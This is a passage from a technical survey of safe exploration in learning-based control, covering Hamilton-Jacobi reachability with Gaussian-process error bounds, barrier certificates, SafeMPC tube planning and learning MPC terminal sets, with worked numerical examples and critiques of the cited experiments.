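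Fisac and colleagues used a simpler model with just height and vertical speed, and limited the height to between 0 and 2.8 m. In their first flight, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so it produced no thrust and the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the ground. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller could make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed a path alternating between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The error bound was ±1.5 m/s² throughout.

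The second flight began with the same bound, but the computer updated it in flight. After collecting 10 seconds of data, the computer fitted a GP and spent about 2 seconds recomputing the safe set. The new set was too large, as in the 2014 experiment. The quadrotor soon measured errors near the edge of the bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the ground. A model based on 20 seconds of data gave a set smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the check caused no further interventions.

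For the third flight, the team used a lighter quadrotor and an error bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan near the ground, which disturbed the vehicle more the lower it flew. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but avoided the disturbed region with it.

The comparisons of flights with and without the online check are good evidence that it helps on a real machine, although each comparison used very few flights. In both papers, the first GP bound certified too large a set, so the good safety record in those flights is due more to the online check than to the GP's 95% intervals.

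Overrides can also slow learning. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, control switched rapidly between the learner and the safety controller at the edge of the safe set, and the learner gained little information about its own policy while the safety controller was flying. Akametalu and colleagues reduced this problem in a simulation of a pendulum on a cart with a 1-metre track by adding a penalty to the learner's objective that grew as $V$ approached zero. The learner completed the task sooner and needed fewer interventions.

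### The cost of solving the game

As with the Lyapunov checks, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Starting from the previous $V$ instead of $l$ when the error bound changes can save time. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that this *warm start* never certifies an unsafe state, although it may give a smaller set than a full computation. The warm start was 1.6 times faster in the paper's examples.

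Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, combine warm starts with adaptive grids and decomposition, which splits a large system into smaller ones. They report updates at least ten times faster than in earlier work, which could handle only about two state variables. They demonstrate the method on a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. Decomposition works best when the parts of a system affect one another only weakly, so this result does not extend to every ten-variable system.

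The grid also introduces numerical errors, which can make the computed $V$ too high. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, therefore fit a GP to the error in $V$ and use the GP's confidence to decide when the safety controller should take over. They tested this on a simulated pursuit game.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids solving the game. The engineer chooses a function $b(x)$ that is positive inside the proposed safe set and zero at its edge, then checks that the controller can keep it from falling too quickly. (Most authors call this function $h$, which here already denotes the prior model.) The condition is

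$$\dot b(x)\ge-\alpha\,b(x)$$

for some constant $\alpha>0$. Over a time step of length $T$, this implies

$$b(x_{t+1})\ge e^{-\alpha T}\,b(x_t),$$

so $b$ can lose at most a fixed fraction of its current value. With $\alpha=1$ per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, that fraction is 9.5%. Since $b$ always keeps at least 90.5% of its value, it never becomes negative.

For the car, $b=s-v^2/(2(a-d))$ works. The distance $s$ alone would not, because it ignores the speed, and a fast car close to the wall cannot stop. If the car brakes by $u$, then $b$ falls at a rate of at most $v(a-u)/(a-d)$, and the condition becomes

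$$u\ge a-\frac{\alpha(a-d)\,b}{v}.$$

At 10 m/s with $d=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the car does not have to brake at 25 m, but it must brake by at least 4 m/s² at 15 m and by the full 5 m/s² at 12.5 m. The barrier condition thus applies the brakes gradually, whereas the reachability override brakes fully, and only at the edge of the safe set. If $d$ were known only to be at most 3, the car would have to brake fully at 25 m.

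Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, add the GP's error bound to the condition:

$$\max_u\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}h(x,u)+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\mu_n(x)-\beta\left|\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\right|\sigma_n(x)+\alpha b(x)\ge0.$$

As in the Lyapunov method, a computer checks this condition on a grid, with a margin to cover the states between grid points. The Lyapunov check fails near the target, but the term $\alpha b$ avoids this problem. A system at rest in the middle of the set has $\dot b=0$, but $b$ is large there, so $\alpha b$ can provide the margin. The condition is hardest to meet at the edge of the set, where $b$ is zero and $\dot b$ alone must provide the margin.

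Wang and colleagues also use the surplus margin to reduce the number of samples. If a state passes with ten times the required margin, the same calculation certifies every state within ten grid spacings. The algorithm therefore needs few samples in the interior but many near the edge.

The algorithm repeatedly measures at the most uncertain state and enlarges the safe set, stopping when the set no longer grows. While the drone flies to each measurement, the algorithm continually solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, the one closest to the desired action.

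### What the larger sets cost

Wang and colleagues compared Lyapunov and barrier certificates on a known system with two state variables, using quadratic functions for both. Their formulas describe ellipses with areas of about 2.6 for the Lyapunov function and 4.3 for the barrier, so the barrier certifies about 65% more area. The barrier's ellipse is larger partly because it need not be centred on the target. The barrier certificate guarantees only that the system stays inside this ellipse, not that it comes to rest.

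They then simulated a quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in an unknown constant wind with a force of 0.1 g. It had to stay inside an ellipsoid 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m high while flying up and down. Its barrier was

$$b=1-\frac{(z+0.8)^2}{0.36}-\mu\dot z^2-\frac{x^2+y^2}{0.16}-\frac{\dot x^2+\dot y^2}{0.25},$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the position. The algorithm could change only $\mu$, which limits the vertical speed. Learning reduced $\mu$ from 6.3 to 0.6, raising the highest certified vertical speed at the centre from 0.40 to 1.29 m/s. The quadrotor never left the certified set.

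This is a large gain given how wrong the model was, but it is in only one direction because the rest of the shape was fixed. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than claimed, because the paper's lemma uses a pointwise error bound as if it were a joint one.

Barrier functions can also guide a separate learning algorithm. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) combines a reinforcement learner with a barrier-based controller and a GP model. In tests on a pendulum and a car-following task, the combination stayed safe throughout training and needed fewer samples to learn than the algorithms it was compared with.

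Reachability gives the largest set for a given error bound, but the computer must solve the game over the whole grid. With a barrier function, it only has to check the chosen set and solve a small optimisation problem at each step, but a poorly chosen shape can exclude many safe states. Lyapunov methods can use checks that need similarly little computation, and they also prove that the system reaches its target. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* suggests using reachability to make its Lyapunov-based sets less conservative.

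Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, Wang and colleagues assume that a controller can always steer the system to the chosen measurement point, but their safety filter may block its path. The filter also keeps the drone inside the certified set, so the GP must predict the dynamics outside the set from measurements taken inside it.

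## Leaving the safe set with a proven way back

The 2018 paper *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* presents SafeMPC, an algorithm that avoids this restriction. It lets the system take measurements outside its known safe set, as long as the controller has already planned a way back. SafeMPC is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several actions ahead, applies only the first, and then plans again from the new state.

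### A safe set made of plans

The engineer supplies limits on the states and actions and a small terminal safe set $X_{\text{safe}}$ with a backup policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. For a self-driving car, the state limits $X$ could be the edges of the lane, the action limits $U$ could be the range of the steering and brakes, and $X_{\text{safe}}$ could be slow driving near the middle of the lane.

A state outside $X_{\text{safe}}$ counts as safe if the planner finds $T$ actions that respect the limits and lead to $X_{\text{safe}}$ for every model error within the bounds. The certified set therefore consists of all states from which the planning problem has a solution. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), which appeared at about the same time, defines its safe set in the same way.

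The designer does not have to construct this set or choose its shape. The controller tests only the current state, so it avoids the grids that limit the Lyapunov and reachability methods to a few state variables. But it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and because the problem is not convex, the solver may miss a plan that exists. This makes the set smaller but cannot add an unsafe state to it.

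The 2018 version requires that the backup policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ never let the system leave $X_{\text{safe}}$. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, weaken this requirement. Once the system has entered $X_{\text{safe}}$, the policy must keep it within the limits $X$ from then on, but may let it leave $X_{\text{safe}}$ for a while. This helps because $X_{\text{safe}}$ has flat faces, and a pendulum near a face and swinging outwards will cross it before turning back, even if it is in no danger of falling.

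### The planning problem

At each step, the controller solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\quad & J(R_0,\dots,R_T)\\ \text{such that}\quad & R_{t+1}=\tilde m(R_t,u_t),\\ & R_t\subset X,\quad u_t(R_t)\subset U,\\ & R_T\subset X_{\text{safe}}.\end{aligned}$$

Each $R_t$ is an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in after $t$ steps of the plan. The first, $R_0$, is the current state. The function $\tilde m$ computes the next ellipsoid from the current one, and the sequence is called a *tube*. The objective $J$ can be anything, such as how well the plan performs a task or how much uncertainty it would remove, because safety depends only on the constraints.

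The actions are feedback rules of the form $u_t(x)=K(x-p_t)+k_t$, where $p_t$ is the centre of the ellipsoid. The optimisation chooses $k_t$, the action at the centre, while the engineer fixes $K$, which steers the system back towards the centre. Without this feedback, the plan would not account for later corrections, and the ellipsoids would quickly become too large to be useful.

Checking the constraints is cheap. If one face of $X$ is $a^\top x\le b$ and the ellipsoid has centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$, the whole ellipsoid lies on the safe side exactly when

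$$a^\top p+\sqrt{a^\top Q\,a}\le b.$$

The square root measures how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards that face. One such inequality per face replaces the thousands of grid points in the earlier methods.

### How the tube widens

To compute the next ellipsoid, $\tilde m$ first moves the present one according to a linear approximation of the prior model $h$, with the feedback included. It then adds an allowance for everything this approximation leaves out. In each state component, the allowance is

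$$\beta_n\sigma_n(\bar z)+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}\,l^2+L_g\,l,$$

where $\bar z$ is the centre of the ellipsoid together with its action, and $l$ is the greatest distance from this centre, in states and actions together. The first term is the model error at the centre, with the confidence scaling $\beta_n$ discussed earlier. The second covers the curvature of $h$. The third covers how much the unknown part $g$ can change between the centre and the edge, given its Lipschitz constant $L_g$.

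These allowances form a box, which $\tilde m$ encloses in an ellipsoid before adding it to the first one. In two dimensions, the smallest such ellipse has 57% more area than the box. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so $\tilde m$ replaces it with a slightly larger one. Both enlargements happen at every step of the plan, and the excess from each step enters the calculation of the next.

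The 2019 proof uses the GP only at the centres, so it needs the error bounds to hold at the $T$ centres of each plan rather than at every input. Koller and colleagues give a second version that linearises the GP's mean along with $h$. For the tube, this version replaces $L_g$ with constants of the learned mean and standard deviation, which a computer can bound because both functions are known. However, $\beta_n$ still depends on the assumed norm of $g$.

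### How long a plan can be

A made-up system with one state variable shows what the widening does to planning. Suppose that feedback shrinks any deviation from the plan to 0.9 of its size at each step, that $L_g$ is 0.2, and that the model error at the centre is at most 0.05. If $g$ depends only on the state, and $h$ is linear, the half-width $w$ of the tube grows as

$$w'=0.9w+0.2w+0.05=1.1w+0.05.$$

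The tube's half-width starts at zero and grows to 0.05 after one step, 0.105 after two, 0.166 after three, 0.232 after four and 0.305 after five. If $X_{\text{safe}}$ reaches from −0.25 to 0.25, a plan can have at most four steps, because after five the tube is too wide to fit even if it is centred at zero.

If new data halve the model error to 0.025, the half-width is 0.237 after seven steps and 0.286 after eight, so plans can have up to seven steps. The table shows how this enlarges the certified set when the planner can move the centre of the tube by at most 0.3 per step. It lists the greatest distance from zero at which a return plan still exists.

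| Steps in the plan | Final half-width, error 0.05 | Furthest safe start, error 0.05 | Final half-width, error 0.025 | Furthest safe start, error 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 1.22 | 0.116 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.305 | none | 0.153 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 0.474 | none | 0.237 | 2.11 |
| 8 | 0.572 | none | 0.286 | none |

With plans fixed at four steps, halving the error enlarges the set by only about 0.1. Most of the growth, from 1.22 to 2.11, comes from the longer plans that the better model allows. But a controller that starts with a seven-step plan finds no solution anywhere, even at the target, and can only run its backup policy.

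Better feedback also helps. If the combined factor were 0.8 instead of 1.1, the half-width would approach 0.25 without exceeding it, and plans of any length would fit.

### When the next problem has no solution

After the first action of a four-step plan, three steps are left, but the next planning problem again requires four. Adding $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ as the fourth action may fail because the tube may not fit into $X_{\text{safe}}$ after one more step. A plan can also fail after a model update because new GP error bounds do not always lie inside the old ones, as Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) note in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*.

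SafeMPC therefore always keeps a stored plan. At the start, the system is in $X_{\text{safe}}$ and the stored plan consists of $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ repeated $T$ times. The controller then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the planning problem from the current state.
2. If there is a solution, store it. If not, keep the remaining actions of the old plan and add $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ at the end.
3. Apply the first action of the stored plan and update the model with the result.

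If the planner keeps failing, the system follows the old plan back to $X_{\text{safe}}$, where the backup policy takes over until a new plan exists.

The safety proof uses induction on $t$ to show that at every time $t$, following the stored plan and then $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ forever would respect the limits. It assumes that all the error bounds hold jointly, which they do with probability at least $1-\delta$.

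The claim holds for the initial stored plan by the assumption about $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose it holds at time $t$, and the controller applies the first action. If the planner finds no new solution, the system continues along a path that the claim at time $t$ already covers, so the claim holds at $t+1$. If the planner finds a solution, the new tube contains the system's true path because the error bounds hold. The tube respects the limits and ends in $X_{\text{safe}}$, where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ can take over, so the claim also holds at $t+1$. The same reasoning covers a plan found at the first step.

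The system therefore stays within the limits at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The risk does not add up over thousands of plans, because the safety of every plan depends on the same joint event.

The fallback protects the system when planning fails, but not when the model is wrong. If an error bound is too narrow, the old plan may miss $X_{\text{safe}}$ as a new one might, and SafeMPC has no separate test like the online check in the quadrotor experiments. The proof also assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that the controller knows the exact current state. Koller and colleagues suggest handling noisy observations by starting the tube from a set of possible states, which would leave the tube less room to grow.

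They do not prove that a new plan will always exist, a property called *recursive feasibility*. Safety does not require it, but a controller that often fails to find a new plan will spend much of its time returning to $X_{\text{safe}}$ instead of exploring. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) handles these failures by planning over a shorter and shorter horizon until the system reaches the terminal set.

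### Exploring the pendulum

The 2018 paper tests SafeMPC on the simulated pendulum from the earlier sections, again with a prior model that underestimates the mass and omits friction. The GP starts with 25 measurements taken under the backup policy inside $X_{\text{safe}}$. There are no limits on the angle or speed, so only the requirement to end in $X_{\text{safe}}$ prevents the pendulum from falling.

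In the first experiment, the program could reset the pendulum to any state before each of 300 measurements. Among the state-action pairs with a return plan, it chose the one with the largest predicted uncertainty. The experiment was repeated for plans of one to five steps. Success was measured by the mutual information between the measurements and the unknown function, which is how much the measurements reduced uncertainty about the function.

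With one-step plans, the measurements stayed close to $X_{\text{safe}}$ and the information gain soon levelled off. Four-step plans covered a much larger area and gave the best result. Five-step plans were too cautious at first because the tube was too wide by the final step. As in the scalar example, the longer plans became useful only after the data had narrowed the tube. The paper therefore suggests starting with short plans and lengthening them when the information gain levels off.

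This experiment measures how far the plans reach but doesn't test whether they work, since the program resets the pendulum after each measurement and never carries out the return. It also relies on knowledge an engineer would not have. The program computes $X_{\text{safe}}$ from the true region of attraction, and in the 2019 version it also designs the backup policy using the true equations. Both versions fix $\beta$ at 2, so the probability in the theorem does not apply to the runs.

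Both papers give the torque limit as 1, probably in scaled units. If the limit were in newton-metres, it would exceed the 0.74 that gravity exerts on this pendulum when it is horizontal, and the motor could hold the pendulum at any angle. But the papers describe the pendulum as falling beyond a certain angle.

### Planning the task and the return together

A return plan is a poor guide to what the system should do next. Koller and colleagues give the example of a racing car approaching a bend. An emergency braking plan may need only a few steps, but judging how steering affects the speed after the bend requires looking much further ahead. The return plan also has to cover the worst case, whereas a plan for the task works better with a forecast of what will probably happen.

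Koller and colleagues show that choosing the best action for the task and then correcting it to the nearest safe one can fail. Their example is a system that moves along the integers. At each step, it can stay or move one place left or right. Only the negative numbers are unsafe. Each step at −1 earns a reward of 2, each step at 1 earns 1, and all other places earn nothing.

Starting from 0, the best action for the task is to go left, which is unsafe, so the correction replaces it with the nearest safe action, which is to stay. The same thing happens at every step, so the system remains at 0 and never earns anything. Going right would also be safe and would earn 1 immediately, but the correction selects staying because it is closer to "left", regardless of where each action leads.

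SafeMPC instead optimises a task plan and a return plan in a single problem, with the condition that both start with the same action:

$$u_0^{\text{task}}=u_0^{\text{return}}.$$

The objective depends on the task plan, and the tube constraints apply to the return plan. In the integer example, going left has no return plan, so the optimisation compares only staying and going right, and with a short task plan it selects going right.

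With a longer task plan, sharing the first action is not enough to keep the system from getting stuck. The printed optimisation problem places no safety limits on the task plan after the shared action, so the plan can be to stay now and go left later. With three moves and a discount factor of 0.9, staying for one step and then spending two at −1 has a predicted value of 3.08, while going right and staying there has 2.44. The system therefore stays at 0, makes the same plan at the next step, and remains stuck. Applying the state limits to the whole task plan prevents this.

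Separate safety filters remain popular because they can work with a controller that ignores the constraints. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes another of their weaknesses, chattering, the kind of rapid switching that Fisac and colleagues saw in their first quadrotor flight. Chattering worsens performance and can even cause a constraint violation. To address it, the paper has the filter look further ahead.

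Other work makes the fallback more useful for the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses a fixed backup policy to test whether a state is recoverable, but when the learner's action fails the test, a task-aware planner chooses the replacement. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) computes a backup trajectory before constructing candidate trajectories for the robot.

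### Exploring without resets

In a second pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues ran SafeMPC for 200 steps without resetting the pendulum. Exploration is harder without resets because the system has to travel to the informative states. In the scalar example with a model error of 0.05, a reset can place the system up to 1.22 from zero. Without a reset, the first step of a four-step plan must leave three steps for the return, so the centre of the tube can be at most 0.92 from zero after that step.

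One experiment compared a controller that chose only the most uncertain next measurement with one that also planned five steps ahead to gather information. The information plan shared its first action with the plan for returning to the safe set, and a penalty kept the two plans close together. The controller with the five-step plan collected more information whenever the return plan was longer than one step.

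Four-step return plans again gave the best result, with five-step plans slightly worse. Three-step and four-step plans had produced similar amounts of information by step 50, but four-step plans were clearly better by step 200. The papers report no failure rates for the pendulum, so these results are evidence about exploration rather than safety.

### The cart-pole results

The 2019 paper reports failures for a harder task with four state variables. A cart has to carry an upright pendulum along a rail from position −2 to 2.6 without letting the pendulum hit the floor. The rail ends at 3.0, leaving little room to overshoot. The GP starts without data, and the program updates it after each episode of 50 steps. Each experiment has eight episodes and six repetitions.

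Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC, using two-step return plans, with "cautious MPC", a controller that has a task plan but no return plan. Cautious MPC enforces the limits approximately, using the probabilities predicted by the GP. Its costs are averaged over successful episodes only.

| Steps in the task plan | Failures, cautious MPC (%) | Cost, cautious MPC | Failures, SafeMPC (%) | Cost, SafeMPC |
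|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5 | 281.88 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 164.26 | 0 | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7 | 153.16 | 0 | 163.42 |

The failure rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 of 48 episodes. Five-step task plans were too short for cautious MPC to predict that an action would lead to a crash. With 15 steps, the main difficulty seems to have been finding a plan that satisfied all the constraints, and the controller had no fallback when it found none.

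SafeMPC had no failures in 144 episodes over the three settings. With the longest task plan, its cost was only 7% higher than that of cautious MPC, which crashed in nearly one in five episodes. With the shortest plan, it was safe but hardly attempted the task. Under the printed cost formula, a cart that never moved would have a total cost of about 108, lower than every cost in the table. Without the formula's factor of 0.1, the total would be about 1,080, so the reported costs probably leave this factor out, in which case a cost above 1,000 means that the cart made almost no progress.

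These are strong results for a simulation, but they do not show how much of the safety comes from the return plans. Unlike cautious MPC, SafeMPC also had a backup policy designed from the true equations. Giving both controllers the same backup policy would have separated the two effects.

Longer return plans did not help on this task. With one or two steps, the cost fell fairly steadily from episode to episode, while with three or four it fluctuated. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer return plans permitted more aggressive movements, and that the system then had to break off the task and recover more often. Without a separate task plan, the controller found no reasonable strategy with return plans of any length.

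### Narrower tubes

SafeMPC's tubes become too wide partly because, like reachability analysis, they allow for a model error that changes from step to step. Suppose a motor is up to 10% stronger or weaker than the model assumes, and the plan is to move one unit out and one unit back. If the motor is 10% too strong, it moves the system 1.1 units each way, so the system returns exactly to its starting point. A tube that treats the steps separately also allows for a motor that is too strong on the way out and too weak on the way back, so it ends with a half-width of 0.2. This unnecessary width is a particular problem for return plans, which often retrace their path.

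*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by drawing complete dynamics functions from the GP and simulating the same plan under each. The paper compares three forecasts for one sequence of actions on a simulated pendulum. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were much too large, partly because it treats the errors as independent and adds up their worst cases. A cautious MPC method's ellipsoids were much too small, partly because random errors tend to cancel when they are treated as independent. The simulated paths of just 20 sampled functions came close to the true range.

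Twenty samples do not provide a proof, since the real system may behave differently from all of them. In 2025, Prajapat and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough to ensure, with a chosen probability, that at least one lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true function everywhere. A narrow tube around each sampled path covers the remaining error. The controller discards samples that new observations contradict, which also makes it possible to prove that a plan will always exist if one exists at the start.

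On a simulated car, SafeMPC's ellipsoids became extremely conservative within 14 steps and soon grew too large to compute, while the sampled tubes covered a manoeuvre of 51 steps. The tightest of these tubes used 20 million samples. A pendulum example needed only 70 samples for a 99.9% guarantee, but one round of optimisation took 105 milliseconds, seven times as long as the pendulum's time step. In both examples, the GP had training data from a grid covering the relevant range of states and actions, which a safe explorer would not have at the start.

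Dubied and colleagues keep the step-by-step calculation but measure distance from the planned path in a way that accounts for the feedback controller. A single number then describes the width of the tube, and a differential equation predicts how it changes. To guarantee that a plan still exists as the model learns, they keep several past GP models, intersect their error bounds and let the optimisation choose a weighted mixture of their means. The method works only if the engineer can find a suitable distance measure and feedback controller, which may not be possible for some systems.

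*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also requires plans to end in a safe set under all dynamics still considered possible, and adds a guarantee about how much the controller will learn. SafeMPC's terminal set is small and stays fixed, so even with a perfect model, its plans must return to that set within $T$ steps, which limits how far the system can go.

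## Enlarging the set to which plans return

In the scalar example above, four-step plans certified every starting state within 1.22 of zero, while eight-step plans certified nothing. If the controller now uses the whole interval from −1.22 to 1.22 as the destination, a four-step plan can start as far out as 2.19. When that plan ends, the controller measures the state and makes a second four-step plan for the rest of the way. The two plans together also take eight steps, but the measurement between them resets the tube's width to zero. Each further repetition adds 0.97 to the distance from which the controller can start, with no improvement in the model.

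A plan can end at any state from which the controller has a safe way to continue, but these states are hard to describe to the planner. In one dimension they form an interval. In general, the controller has only the separate states at which it has found a plan, and a tube of nonzero width cannot end at a single point, so some argument is needed to show that the states between those points are also safe destinations.

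A controller can also work without a terminal set. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, build on such a controller and accept that it may work from fewer starting states.

### Filling the gaps between certified states

In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger fill the gaps for systems of the form

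$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices and $w_t$ can be anything in a bounded set $W$. This set must cover everything the linear model gets wrong. All the guarantees depend on it.

The controller plans states $z_i$ and actions $v_i$ as if there were no disturbance, then corrects for deviations with the feedback $u=v_i+K(x-z_i)$. The deviation $e=x-z$ follows $e_{t+1}=(A+BK)e_t+w_t$. The engineer computes a set $\Omega$ that this deviation never leaves. For example, if the feedback halves the deviation at each step and the disturbance is at most 0.1, $\Omega$ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, because half of 0.2, plus 0.1, is 0.2. The tube therefore has the same width at every step.

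Given an action $u_L$ proposed by a learning algorithm, the controller solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{z,\,v,\,u}\quad & \|u_L-u\|\\ \text{such that}\quad & z_{i+1}=Az_i+Bv_i,\\ & z_i\in X\ominus\Omega,\quad v_i\in U\ominus K\Omega,\\ & z_N\in X_{\text{safe}}\ominus\Omega,\\ & x-z_0\in\Omega,\quad u=v_0+K(x-z_0).\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\ominus$ means that the set on the left shrinks by the width of the tube. The controller applies the proposed action unchanged if that action has a return plan. Otherwise, it applies the closest action that has one. If no plan exists, it follows the rest of the last plan and then the terminal set's policy, as SafeMPC does.

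Every state at which this problem had a solution is certified. Wabersich and Zeilinger take the convex hull of these states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them (for points on a page, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). They prove that the whole hull is safe if the optimisation problem is convex.

The proof mixes plans. Let $x^a$ and $x^b$ be certified states with plans $(z^a,v^a)$ and $(z^b,v^b)$, and let $x=\lambda x^a+(1-\lambda)x^b$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Mix the plans in the same proportion, so that $z_i=\lambda z_i^a+(1-\lambda)z_i^b$ and $v_i=\lambda v_i^a+(1-\lambda)v_i^b$. Because the dynamics are linear,

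$$Az_i+Bv_i=\lambda z_{i+1}^a+(1-\lambda)z_{i+1}^b=z_{i+1}.$$

The mixture is therefore a trajectory of the model. It respects the limits because a convex set contains every mixture of its members. For the same reason, $z_N$ lies in the shrunken terminal set and $x-z_0$ lies in $\Omega$. So $x$ has a return plan too, and repeated mixing extends this result to every point in the hull.

The hull can now serve as the terminal set for new plans. From anywhere in it, the controller can plan a return to the previous terminal set, and from there to the one before. The next round of the proof requires the enlarged terminal set to be convex as well. The union of the hull and the old set may not be convex, but it is once the hull contains the old set.

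Nonlinear dynamics break the argument. Consider the made-up system

$$x_{t+1}=2-x_t^2+u_t,\qquad |x|\le1.5,\quad |u|\le0.2.$$

With no action, a system at 1 stays there and a system at −1 moves to 1, so both states are safe. The midpoint, 0, is unsafe because the next state lies between 1.8 and 2.2 whatever the controller does, which is outside the limits. The mixed plan would go from 0 to 1, but the real system cannot follow it. The proof fails even for linear dynamics when there are obstacles, because the midpoint between two safe positions on opposite sides of a pillar is inside the pillar.

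Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper, using a model with 20% errors in its parameters. The position had to stay between −1 and 1 and the velocity between −0.4 and 1. They computed $\Omega$ from 600 measurements of the true system. It is an ellipse that extends 0.15 in position and 0.29 in velocity and covers about 4% of the permitted area. It also served as the first terminal set.

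The proposed actions were a sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative measurements. They violated the limits within the first few steps when applied directly. With the certification scheme, the system stayed within the limits, and the controller changed the actions only near the edge of the safe set. In a second simulation with ten-step plans, the controller added all the planned states to the hull, including those the system never visited. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered "a significant portion of the state space"; the paper plots the set but does not give its area.

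The set grew only because the controller recorded more places where plans exist, not because the model improved. The set can therefore never exceed the largest one that is safe for the original $W$.

One weakness of the test is that a safe explorer could not have collected its 600 measurements, which were spread uniformly. Calculated from the printed matrices, the model's error reaches 0.09 within the permitted area but only 0.014 inside the first terminal set. An explorer confined to that set would have seen errors less than a sixth of the true maximum and computed too narrow a tube. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a probability of 0.97 that $\Omega$ is valid for all possible disturbances, but the theorem they use limits only the chance that one newly drawn disturbance violates the condition.

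### Reusing completed trajectories

When a machine repeats the same task, its successful runs provide another source of safe destinations. If it once travelled from a state to the goal without violating a limit, it can do so again. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) collect the states from all successful runs in a *sampled safe set*. Each new plan has to end at one of these states, and the plan's cost includes the recorded cost of finishing the task from there. The method needs a first successful run from another source, and for a racing car they suggest using a simple path-following controller at very low speed.

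They prove that once the controller finds a first plan, a plan exists at every later step, and that the cost never rises from one run to the next. At every step, the controller can keep the rest of its old plan and append the next recorded action.

The proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances. For a deterministic machine, replaying recorded actions from a recorded state is safe even if the model is wrong, because the machine will do what it did before. But a new plan has to end exactly at a recorded state, and only a perfect model can ensure that. The method therefore learns a terminal set and a cost while taking the dynamics as known.

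In one simulation, the task was to bring a linear system with a position and a velocity to rest at zero, starting from a position of −3.95. Plans had four steps, and the best four-step plan from the start comes to rest 0.1 short of the goal. The recorded states gave the planner closer destinations. The cost fell from 57.20 in the initial run to 49.93 in the first run with the new controller, and then to 49.92, which matched the exact optimum. The sampled safe set meanwhile grew from 62 to 182 points. In a second simulation, a car had to drive around an obstacle in as few steps as possible. The number of steps fell from 39 to 21 after one run and to 16 after four.

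Almost all of the first system's improvement came in one run, and the later points made little difference. The new points suit a repeated task but are less useful for exploration, because they lie close to the path the task already requires. Checking whether a plan ends at one of many separate points also makes the optimisation problem hard to solve, even for linear systems.

*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli, 2019) extends the idea to systems with bounded disturbances. A recorded path is no longer enough, because it reflects only the disturbances that occurred. Suppose an action of −0.5 moved a system from 1.0 to 0.45, and disturbances can be as large as 0.1 in either direction. Next time, the same action from 1.0 could lead anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the controller may have no safe way to continue from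 0.6.

They therefore store the set of states that each plan could have reached under any disturbance, and take the convex hull of these sets and the previous terminal set. To stay in the hull, the controller writes the current state as a weighted average of the hull's stored points and averages their stored actions with the same weights. The proof again relies on linearity and assumes that $A$ and $B$ are known exactly. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) uses the same property of convex hulls but approximates the reachable states from recorded runs.

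Storing the exact sets takes a lot of memory. If the set of disturbances has four corners, the possible states after $k$ steps can have $4^k$ corners, so a ten-step plan can add as many as 349,525 points at every time step. Rosolia and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and suggest using a simpler description of the disturbance or the feedback. To enlarge the set quickly, they start new runs at the edge of the region where the current controller works. This is easy in simulation, but a real machine needs a reset or a safe way to reach that edge.

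### Recomputing the set as models are ruled out

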